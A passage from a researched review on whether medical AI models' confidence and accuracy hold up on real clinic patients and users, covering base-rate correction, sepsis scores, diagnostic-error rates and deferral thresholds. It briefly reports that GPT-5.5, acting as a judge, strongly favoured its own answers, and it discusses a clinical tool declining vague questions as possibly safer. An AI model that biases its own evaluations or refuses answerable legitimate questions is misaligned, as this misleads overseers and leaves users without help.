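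This correction cannot recover a diagnosis to which the model gave zero probability, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) makes this point about systems that first draw up a short list of candidates. The five options in an exam question are such a list, and a patient's disease may not be among them.

The old base rate is also hard to estimate. Exam writers choose diseases for teaching value, and a collection may hold only a few cases of any one complaint. If the disease is the answer in 8 of 20 such cases, the best estimate is 40%, but the writers' underlying rate could plausibly be between 19% and 64%. The corrected probability would be 42% at the low end of that range and 9% at the high end. If the prompt mentions that the patient is in general practice, the model may already have lowered its estimate,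 and the formula would then correct for the setting twice.

### Estimating an unknown base rate

A clinic often doesn't know what share of its patients have a disease. Saerens and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate this share from the model's own output, without any confirmed diagnoses. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the method, which starts from the old base rate, corrects every patient's probabilities, and takes their average as the new base rate. It then repeats the correction and averaging until the base rate stops changing.

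In the example, 120 of the clinic's 1,000 patients have an abnormal test. The estimate starts at 40%, falls to 30%, 23% and 18%, and eventually settles at the true 4%.

The estimate would rarely be so exact with real data. The number of abnormal tests among 1,000 patients could easily be 100 or 140 by chance instead of 120, which would move the estimate to 0% or 8%. Confirming the diagnosis in about 90 randomly chosen patients would estimate the base rate roughly as precisely as testing 1,000 patients without confirming their diagnoses. The difference between those numbers of patients would be smaller with a more informative test.

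The method also attributes every difference between exam and clinic to the base rate. If the test were abnormal in 15% of the clinic's patients without the disease instead of 10%, perhaps because many of them have some other illness, the estimated base rate would be about 14%, although the true rate was still 4%.

The correction also fails when the model is badly calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that reaching the true base rate requires complete calibration and a reasonably accurate model. Temperature scaling, the standard fix for exam confidence, may not be enough. In the 2019 paper's test on images, it left the average probability of each class systematically different from the class's true share. The "bias-corrected" version in that paper's title adds an adjustment for each class.

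Base rates can also change within one clinic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of an outbreak, when the same symptoms should lead to different probabilities.

### Harder cases and poorer records

Now take a model that gives 88% confidence on every case. It is right on 95% of typical cases and 60% of atypical ones. If an exam has 80% typical cases and 20% atypical ones, its accuracy is

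$$0.80 \times 95\% + 0.20 \times 60\% = 88\%,$$

so it is perfectly calibrated. In a clinic where half of the cases are atypical, its accuracy is 77.5%, and it is overconfident by 10.5 points.

This can happen without any disease becoming rarer or more common, so correcting for base rates won't help. The clinic could predict the drop from its share of atypical cases and the model's accuracy on each kind, but somebody would first have to sort the cases and confirm the diagnoses. A model that gave 95% confidence on typical cases and 60% on atypical ones would stay calibrated whatever the mix. Van Amsterdam makes the general point that when a model's miscalibration differs between kinds of patient, a new mix of patients usually changes its average calibration.

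Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described it in 1978, warning that a test can look excellent when researchers compare very sick patients with healthy people, but do worse among patients whose illness is early or resembles another. In 1992, Mark Lachs and colleagues found that the dipstick test for urinary infection detected 92% of infections in patients whose symptoms had already made an infection likely, but only 56% in the others. A likelihood ratio from one group of patients may therefore be wrong for another, so the base-rate formula, which assumes that the ratio stays the same, may be wrong too.

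Incomplete records can make a model's estimates wrong even if the patients are identical. Suppose the clinic's notes mention only half of the abnormal blood tests, and the model treats a test that isn't mentioned as normal. Even after a perfect correction for base rates, the model would give a patient whose test isn't mentioned a 1.8% chance of the disease. The real chance would be 3.0%, because some of these patients had an abnormal result that nobody wrote down. With a serious disease, that difference could affect whether the patient is safe to send home.

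### Estimates before and after a test

One way to see whether a model uses sensible base rates is to ask for the probability of a disease before and after a test. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 this way on five short cases that 553 clinicians had answered in 2018 and 2019, running each case 100 times. The table gives the median estimates for four of the cases.

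| Case | Stage | Reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Before the test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| | After a positive test | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | Before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| | After a positive test | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | Before the test | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
| | After a positive test | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
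| Urinary infection | Before the test | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
| | After a positive test | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |

In the pneumonia case, the initial probability estimates from both GPT-4 and the clinicians were about twice the correct value or more. Learning medicine from written cases, where a cough and a fever often turn out to be pneumonia, might lead to this mistake, but the study did not test where the estimates came from.

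In the heart case, GPT-4's estimate before the test was right, but it raised that estimate too much after the result. Going from 3% to 69% implies a likelihood ratio of about 72, while the reference figures imply a ratio of two or three. Correcting the base rate could not have fixed this, because it was already right. In the pneumonia case, GPT-4 got both the base rate and the size of the update wrong. Its implied ratio was about 7, and the reference ratio is about 2.6.

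In the urinary case, the question presented the patient as having a urinary infection, but the patient only had bacteria in the urine without symptoms. Some clinicians noticed the error, but GPT-4 did not. A referral letter that names the wrong disease could mislead in the same way.

GPT-4's answers were also fairly consistent. Half of its 100 estimates of the probability of pneumonia before the test lay between 69% and 78%, far above the reference range, so repeating the question would not have revealed the error.

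The fifth case included the numbers needed to calculate the chance of disease after a positive test. GPT-4 correctly answered 2%, while the median clinician answered 95%. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic when it had the figures, so a clinic might try putting its own base rates in the prompt, although the heart case suggests the model would also need likelihood ratios. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but a hospital could repeat the test on a new model in an afternoon.

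### One sepsis score in many hospitals

The best evidence on moving a model between hospitals comes from an older kind of system. Epic, a company whose records software many American hospitals use, sells a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent results from 11 sites and got 0.65. The sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two worst results came from the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of admissions. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that a 2021 validation included in that review also found poor calibration.

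Van Amsterdam's argument suggests that the AUROCs would have been similar if the base rate had been the only difference. But sepsis scores are partly diagnostic and partly predictive, and the patients also differed in other ways.

Epic has since released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it.

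| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed who had sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth. On that basis alone, a larger share of Michigan's flagged patients should have had sepsis, but the share was smaller. If the model had ruled out patients without sepsis as well at Michigan as it did at MetroHealth, about 39% of Michigan's flagged patients would have had sepsis instead of 13%. It seems that Michigan's patients were harder to classify, which outweighed the effect of their higher base rate. Wong and colleagues point out that Michigan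 and Oregon are referral centres with more complex patients, and that sepsis that starts in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive.

The cut-off scores are less clear evidence, because tuning had made the four models slightly different. Still, a hospital that used MetroHealth's cut-off of 35 at Michigan would have caught fewer cases than it expected, probably well under 60%.

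Without a blood count, the model gives no reliable score in the first hour, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before a count was available. The AUROC excludes those patients, so the model is less useful across all patients with sepsis than the table suggests.

A shift can also make a model underestimate risk. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a score for primary care that researchers then tested on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, 37% of whom had sepsis. Its two versions distinguished well between patients with and without sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.84, but 1.4 to 1.5 times as many patients had sepsis as the scores predicted.

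### Puzzle cases from a medical journal

Medical journals choose case reports for being instructive, so the reports are a poor guide to how common diseases are. Suppose a complaint has a rare cause in one patient in 1,000 and a common cause in the rest. If a journal is 999 times as likely to publish a case with the rare cause, half of its published cases of that complaint will have the rare cause. A model that gave the rare cause 90% confidence could be perfectly calibrated on the journal's cases, but for ordinary patients with the same findings, the right confidence would be about 0.9%.

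Microsoft's MAI-DxO shows why this matters for current systems. It uses a single language model to play a panel of five doctors, who ask questions, order tests and commit to a diagnosis once their certainty passes a threshold. *Science* published the evaluation, which used 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the cases as "highly unusual". According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of them. Physicians solved 36% with reference works and 22% without.

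This is an impressive result on hard cases, but it leaves out the patients a clinic sees most. The 2025 preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) acknowledges that none of the puzzle patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the study could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. A system could score very well on such cases by always suspecting something serious. In general practice, that would lead to many unnecessary scans and biopsies.

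The *Science* version partly addresses this with a separate set of more typical emergency cases. MAI-DxO was right on 80% of those and physicians on 47%, so its advantage was not confined to puzzles. Its lead was smaller, though, at 33 percentage points compared with at least 47 on the puzzles.

The test results in the simulation were probably also cleaner than those in a hospital. When the system or a physician ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, another language model generated a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case. This was sensible because answering "not available" would have revealed which tests were irrelevant. But real patients have borderline results and harmless abnormalities that don't fit the rest of the case, and these can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

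These figures all measure accuracy, so they don't show whether MAI-DxO was overconfident. They still give a clinic reason to check the certainty threshold on its own patients, because a threshold that is safe when every patient has a notable disease may be far too low when most don't.

### Recalibrating on local patients

A clinic that has confirmed diagnoses for some of its own patients can correct the model's probabilities directly. The usual method converts each probability $p$ to the logarithm of its odds, then adjusts it with two numbers, an intercept $a$ and a slope $b$:

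$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The intercept raises or lowers all the probabilities together. Correcting for the base rate of a single disease is the special case in which $b$ is 1 and $a$ is calculated from the two base rates. In the example at the start of this section, $a$ is −2.77, which turns 80% into 20%.

The slope changes how extreme the probabilities are. A slope of 0.5 turns 99% into 91% and 80% into 67%, which would suit a model whose probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%. For a choice between two answers, temperature scaling adjusts only the slope, so it can't correct a model that consistently overestimates the probability of a disease.

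The advantage over the base-rate formula is that the clinic doesn't need to know why the model is miscalibrated. Local data reflect rarer diseases, harder cases and poorer records all at once. The cost is the number of patients required. An intercept alone needs the fewest, because it mainly depends on how many patients have the disease. Checking calibration across the whole range of probabilities needs far more, and the 2019 paper by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues mentions a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. For a disease that affects 4% of patients, that means confirming the diagnosis in about 5,000 people. A language model that considers hundreds of diseases would need its own intercept for each one, and most clinics will never see enough cases of the rarer ones. (Grouping diseases by specialty would help, at the price of hiding differences within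 each group.)

Like temperature scaling, recalibration can't add information that the model's confidence lacks. The model that gave 88% on every case would now give 77.5% on every case. With a threshold of 80%, the clinic would go from deferring nobody to deferring everybody, including the typical patients on whom the model is right 95% of the time. To do better, the clinic would need a way to tell typical cases from atypical ones, such as the patient's age or number of other illnesses, and enough confirmed diagnoses to recalibrate each group separately.

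The new numbers also apply only to the clinic that produced them, and only until its patients or records change. Any bias in which diagnoses get confirmed will affect them too. Doctors order more tests for patients who seem ill, so if a clinic recalibrates only on tested patients, the model will overestimate disease in everyone else.

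## Checking models against real patients and real users

A clinic that wants to check a model's confidence on the clinic's own patients has to know which of the model's diagnoses were right. Exam questions come with official answers, but the clinic has to work out the answers for its patients from their records and what happened to them later. It will get some of these answers wrong, and each mistake will count for or against the model. Research on diagnostic error gives some idea of how reliable these answers can be.

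### How researchers decide that a diagnosis was wrong

The usual method is chart review, in which clinicians read a patient's records afterwards and judge the diagnosis. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used it in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* to study 347 randomly chosen patients in the internal medicine wards of five Swiss hospitals. Two internists read each record separately and rated, from 1 to 7, whether the doctors had missed an opportunity to make the right diagnosis in time. A rating of 5 or more counted as an error, and senior colleagues helped settle disagreements. The reviewers ultimately found errors in 52 patients, or 15%.

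The reviewers initially agreed on 86% of the records. Most records contained no error, so even two people who each flagged one record in eight at random would agree 78% of the time. Both reviewers found an error in only 18 records. They disagreed on 48 others, and 32 of those were judged to be errors after discussion, so the reviewers initially disagreed about most of the errors. These figures add up to 50 errors, two fewer than the published total.

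An error in this sense is also different from a wrong diagnosis. Doctors took several days to recognise one patient's epilepsy, and the delay counted as an error even though the final diagnosis was right. Missing a disease that nobody could have recognised at the time doesn't count as an error. The 15% therefore doesn't mean that doctors were right about 85% of their patients, and it shouldn't be compared with a model's accuracy. A clinic testing a model should ask its reviewers what the patient had, not whether somebody made an error.

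Another method is to compare an early diagnosis with a later one. A 2026 Swiss study, *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, calls the differences "discrepancies" because diagnostic error is harder to establish.

Autopsy is a more thorough check on a diagnosis. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* reports that, in one intensive care unit, autopsy findings differed from the diagnosis made in life in 23.1% of cases. But autopsies only cover patients who died, and *Agreement Between Clinical and Anatomopathological Diagnoses in Pediatric Intensive Care* reports that many institutions perform them in 10% of deaths or fewer.

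A panel of experts can decide cases that no test will settle, but its members may all be wrong. *Framing diagnostic error* warns that errors can stay hidden when several clinicians agree on a diagnosis.

These methods work least well for people with apparently minor illnesses, the patients a clinic would most like a model to handle. They go home without a scan, and nobody reviews their records. If they don't come back, the clinic may assume the diagnosis was right, but some will have recovered from an illness that nobody identified, and others will have gone to a different hospital.

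### How common diagnostic errors are

Published diagnostic error rates run from about 5% to 23%, largely because researchers study different patients and count different things. *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) combined three American studies. Two used computer searches for warning signs, such as an unexpected return visit, and the third examined lung cancer patients. Healio (2014) reports a combined rate of 5.08% of adult outpatients, or about 12 million people a year, and says about half of the errors could have caused severe harm. The lung cancer study found errors in 127 of 587 cases, which is 22% of the patients with lung cancer but only 0.013% of the general population per year, so readers need to know which population a rate covers to interpret it.

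*Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate that 5.7% of visits to American emergency departments involve a diagnostic error, or about 7 million patients a year. There is little evidence behind estimates of this size. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* notes that a federal report's figure of 7.4 million was extrapolated from four small studies outside the United States.

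Auerbach and colleagues (2024) had two clinicians review the records of 2,428 patients who had died or moved to intensive care, and found errors in 23%. Because these patients had done badly, the rate doesn't apply to all hospital patients, and one of the researchers said in a Brigham and Women's Hospital press release that the study does not give the overall frequency of errors in hospital. HealthDay's *One in 14 Hospitalized Patients Face Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024) reports a rate of about 7% for general medical inpatients. The Swiss figure for harmful errors works out to 12%. Marx and colleagues suggest that their higher error rates may reflect a broader definition and a different review process.

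### What a faulty answer key does to calibration

Mistakes in the reference standard can make a good model look dangerous. In the worked example, model B was right on all 80 of its answers at 100% confidence and on ten of its 20 at 50%. Suppose that the questions are now patients, that the reference diagnosis is wrong for one patient in ten at each confidence level, and that a wrong reference diagnosis never matches the model's answer. Eight of B's answers at 100% confidence would then count as wrong, and so would one of its ten right answers at 50%.

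| Model B | Reference always right | Reference wrong for one patient in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 90% | 81% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Error among the 80 confident answers | 0% | 10% |

Errors in the reference diagnoses do the most damage among the confident answers, which are the ones a clinic would accept. They also limit how low an error rate a clinic can demonstrate. If 5% of the reference diagnoses are wrong, a model that is always right will appear to be wrong 5% of the time, and testing more patients won't bring that figure down to 1%.

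An overconfident model can also look well calibrated if it makes the same mistakes as the reference diagnoses. Suppose a model is 90% confident about each of 100 patients and right about 80. If the clinic uses its doctors' diagnoses as the reference, and the doctors made the same mistake as the model in ten of the other 20 cases, the model scores 90% and looks perfectly calibrated. This is a real risk when a model reads the doctors' notes, because what doctors suspect affects what they ask about and write down.

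A clinic that re-examines the cases in which the model and the reference disagree should also re-examine a random sample of those in which they agree. Reviewing only the disagreements saves work, but it can turn an apparent error into a right answer and never the reverse, so the model's score can only rise. The reviewers shouldn't see the model's answer, and they should record how sure they are of their own. The clinic can then report results separately for patients with a firm diagnosis, though these will tend to be the easier cases.

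### Emergency patients in Boston

The most prominent comparison between a language model and doctors on real patients is by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a preprint that *Science* published in revised form in April 2026. It tested o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024, on 79 randomly selected patients whom a Boston emergency department had admitted to hospital. (The *Science* version has 76, as Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, reports.)

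The model and two internists each received the text of the patient's record at three stages and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists read the entire record, including follow-up visits, to decide what each patient really had. They then graded the lists without being told whether a doctor or the model had written each one, and said they couldn't tell for about 84% of them. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

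| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

At triage, o1 was ahead of the first physician by nine patients and the second by 14. On admission, it led the first physician by only three patients, which could easily be chance. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession, and both were judging patients they had never met. Still, o1 did at least as well as the physicians at every stage, using ordinary hospital records that nobody had tidied up for a test. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that the result shows the models' diagnostic ability isn't just a product of written test cases, but doesn't mean that deploying such a model would improve care.

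The percentages overstate how often a clinic could act on the model's answer, because a list of five is easier to get right than a single diagnosis. On 143 published puzzle cases in the same preprint, an earlier version of the model, o1-preview, listed the right diagnosis 78% of the time but put it first only 52% of the time. The model also had help in reaching its diagnoses, because the records included a presumptive diagnosis even at triage and the admitting doctors' assessment and plan by the time of admission. The two physicians saw the same material, so the comparison with them is fair.

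Brodeur and colleagues did not measure the model's confidence on these patients. Their only probability estimates come from five short written cases that Rodman had earlier used with GPT-4. On those cases, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4 had, with better estimates in the heart case. The emergency experiment would have suited a test of calibration, because the accuracy of o1's lists rose by 14 percentage points between triage and admission. A well-calibrated model's confidence that its list contained the diagnosis should have risen by about as much.

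The choice of patients also matters for deferral. Everyone in the study was ill enough to need a hospital bed, but a clinic would want to give a model the straightforward patients, most of whom go home.

### When every patient gets the same probability

In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025), Gao, Myers and colleagues measured models' confidence on real patients. They turned the vital signs, blood results and similar data of each of 660 people at a large American hospital into a sentence. Two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, then assessed whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) or heart failure. Physicians had established the true diagnoses by reviewing the patients' charts.

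The researchers asked the model to state how likely the disease was. They also asked it a yes-or-no question and used the token probability of "yes" as a second estimate. AUROC measures how well these probabilities separate patients with the disease from patients without it. It averaged 0.51 for stated confidence and 0.50 for token probability, about what random guessing would give.

The token probabilities were between 32.3% and 33.7% for every patient and disease. The third row of the table is an addition that shows the ECE of an imaginary model that answers 33% every time. That ECE is the distance between 33% and the share of patients who have the disease.

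| | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| ECE of token probability (Mistral / Llama) | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.25 |
| ECE of always answering 33% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| ECE of a conventional classifier | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The real ECEs are close to those of the imaginary model and mostly reflect how common each disease was in this hospital, rather than how well the models distinguished between patients. For sepsis, both models had a lower ECE than a conventional machine-learning classifier that the researchers trained on the same kind of data, although the classifier was much better at finding the patients with sepsis. A hospital that compared the three by ECE alone would have chosen one of the two models that couldn't tell its patients apart.

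Stated confidence was also erratic. Llama's ECE for heart failure was 0.77, but adding the patient's sex to the description lowered it to 0.01. A hospital that had tested only the second prompt would have thought the model was almost perfectly calibrated.

The models' internal representations contained some useful information about the patients. A classifier trained on Mistral's representation of each record had an AUROC of 0.71 for sepsis. But this approach requires several hundred patients with confirmed diagnoses and a separate classifier for each disease.

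This result is not directly comparable with the higher AUROCs that Bentegeac and colleagues found for token probability on exam questions. Those AUROCs measure how well the probability separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The two studies also used different questions and prompts, and Gao and colleagues did not test their models on exam questions. Their models are old and were given only a string of measurements, with no symptoms or history. The experiment does show that the probability a model assigns to the word "yes" can be unrelated to the patient's chance of having the disease, so a hospital would have to check how the two are related for any model it uses.

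Researchers have tested models' accuracy on real patient records far more widely than they have tested the models' confidence. *BRIDGE* (2025) is a benchmark of 87 tasks drawn from clinical data in nine languages. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, it tested 95 models and found that even the strongest were unreliable on everyday clinical documentation. *BRIDGE* also found that most models with extra medical training did worse than general-purpose ones, partly because their training text came from medical literature instead of patients' records.

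### Questions from practising doctors

In June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested AI tools on exam questions and on 100 real queries from physicians. They compared three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two products built for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Gemini scored 97.4% on the exam questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. For the real queries, three physicians from a group of 12 judged each response without knowing its source, according to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026). The general-purpose models also did better on these queries, as the exam scores had predicted.

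A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. In it, 149 physicians, matched to the questions by specialty, compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence won on accuracy more often than it lost, by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21 points.

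There are reasons to be suspicious of both studies. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection for the second study and paid the physicians. The questions also came from the company's own users. OpenEvidence accuses Vishwanath's team of an undisclosed conflict of interest, which the team denies. It also objects that the general-purpose models may have seen the exam questions in training. That objection is fair for the exam scores but doesn't explain the result on the 100 real queries. The studies also tested different versions of some models on different questions, so both results could be right.

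A deeper problem is that neither set of real questions had an answer key, so physicians judged which answer was better, and they often disagreed. In the second study, two physicians who saw the same pair of answers agreed about 75% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities they rated, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Length also seems to have influenced them. Every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

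AI judges are no substitute for the physicians. Feng, Patel and colleagues had the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs. The models usually agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The combined ranking from all three models had almost no correlation with the physicians' ranking (−0.07). A clinic that used one language model to mark another's diagnoses could get a reference standard that contains the shared mistakes described earlier.

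Preference tests can also penalise a system for declining to answer, because a judge who compares a full answer with a refusal will usually prefer the answer. UpToDate's tool sometimes declines vague or risky questions. The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reports that the chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner argued this may be safer. The company has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound in principle. Finding out whether the refusals were wise would require checking whether the questions could be answered safely.

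### When members of the public use a model

All of these tests gave the model information that a health professional had written. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people supply it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

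The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant read up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

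| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Participants who used a model chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than theirs.

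The table shows that information was lost at two points. Some never reached the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed. Two participants given the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

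More was lost after the model had answered. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them relevant, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones. Part of this loss is due to the scoring, because participants named only 1.3 conditions on average and a shorter list is less likely to include a relevant one. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The study recorded the participants' confidence but not the models', so we can't tell whether that impression was justified.

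The first loss matters most for calibration. If a model is right 95% of the time with the full scenario, 95% confidence is accurate there, but the same confidence is 29 points too high in conversation if the model is right only 66% of the time.

### Would an exam or a simulation have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have revealed the problem. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with how well participants using it did on the matching scenario. The exam scores were nearly always higher and had little relation to the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants who used it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

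They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, choosing the right action 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. Their results were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. Scenarios in which simulated patients had trouble choosing the right action were only slightly more likely to be hard for real people, and there was no visible relationship for naming conditions. This is a reason for caution about the staged consultations in the section on missing information, many of which also used constructed patients.

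The lack of a relationship is less certain than the gap in scores. There were only ten scenarios per model, and some exam scores are based on very few questions (six for tinnitus), so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. But even a strong relationship would not have shown that participants would do no better with a model than without it.

One obvious objection is that the models are old, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024 and all three have been replaced. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they consider it unclear whether people would get more out of them. Better medical knowledge alone could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models already named a relevant one about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. They had more room to improve at choosing the right action,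 where they averaged 56%.

A newer model could also do better by asking whether the headache had come on suddenly, which would recover some of the missing facts, or by giving one clear recommendation instead of two or three possibilities, which people might follow more often. Both improvements are plausible, but they depend on how the model conducts a conversation, so only a test with real users can confirm them. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to play a part. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

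### How far accuracy and calibration have carried over

Models' accuracy on exam questions has carried over best to real cases where professionals collected the information. Given real emergency records, a model from 2024 matched or beat two physicians, and later models are probably better. Accuracy carried over poorly when members of the public had to describe their symptoms and interpret the reply. Even the favourable evidence is narrow. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons between physicians and AI still use simulated cases and do not establish safety in real care.

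There is little evidence on whether calibration on exam questions carries over to real patients and users. Gao et al. compared models' probabilities with real diagnoses, but the two models they tested are outdated and were given only measurements. Brodeur et al. and Bean et al. tested models in more realistic conditions but did not record the models' confidence.

A hospital could begin to test whether a model's confidence is reliable for real patients by recording the model's diagnosis and confidence when each patient arrives. Some weeks later, reviewers who haven't seen the model's output would establish the diagnosis. To measure a 5% error rate among diagnoses above a chosen confidence threshold to within two percentage points, the hospital would need about 450 patients with such diagnoses. The reviewers would also need to be wrong much less often than the model.

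## Setting the rule for passing cases to a clinician

Once a clinic has measured a model's confidence on its own patients, it has to choose how confident the model must be to handle a case without a clinician. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. More complex rules account for clinicians' errors as well as the model's, or offer a statistical guarantee about the error rate.

### A fixed threshold

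C. K. Chow worked out the best fixed threshold in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. If declining to answer is $c$ times as bad as answering wrongly, where $c$ is a fixed fraction, the machine should answer only when its chance of being right is above $1-c$. For example, if declining is 20% as bad as an error, the threshold is 80%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figure to show that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. The machine answers whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%. In a clinic, miscalibration therefore does harm only when it moves a case across the threshold, whereas ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy.

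A clinic may find it hard to assign a numerical penalty to a deferral. It could instead limit the error on accepted cases and let the model decide as many cases as possible within that limit, or fix the coverage to match its clinicians' capacity and minimise the error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all of these aims lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts a case when its expected loss from error is below a cut-off. With an error limit or a fixed coverage, the clinic can find the cut-off by trying different values on past patients. The model's confidence then has to rank the cases correctly, but it doesn't have to be calibrated.

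### Error against coverage in epilepsy prescribing

Researchers show the effect of different thresholds by plotting accepted-case error against coverage. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for such a curve from two Ugandan centres that treat children with epilepsy. A language model read each child's notes and predicted which drugs the specialist had prescribed. The system was first run on 50 practice patients from centre A, and it added lessons to its prompt when its mistakes followed a pattern. This produced a series of prompts, and the model's confidence in a prescription depended on how many of the five best prompts led to it.

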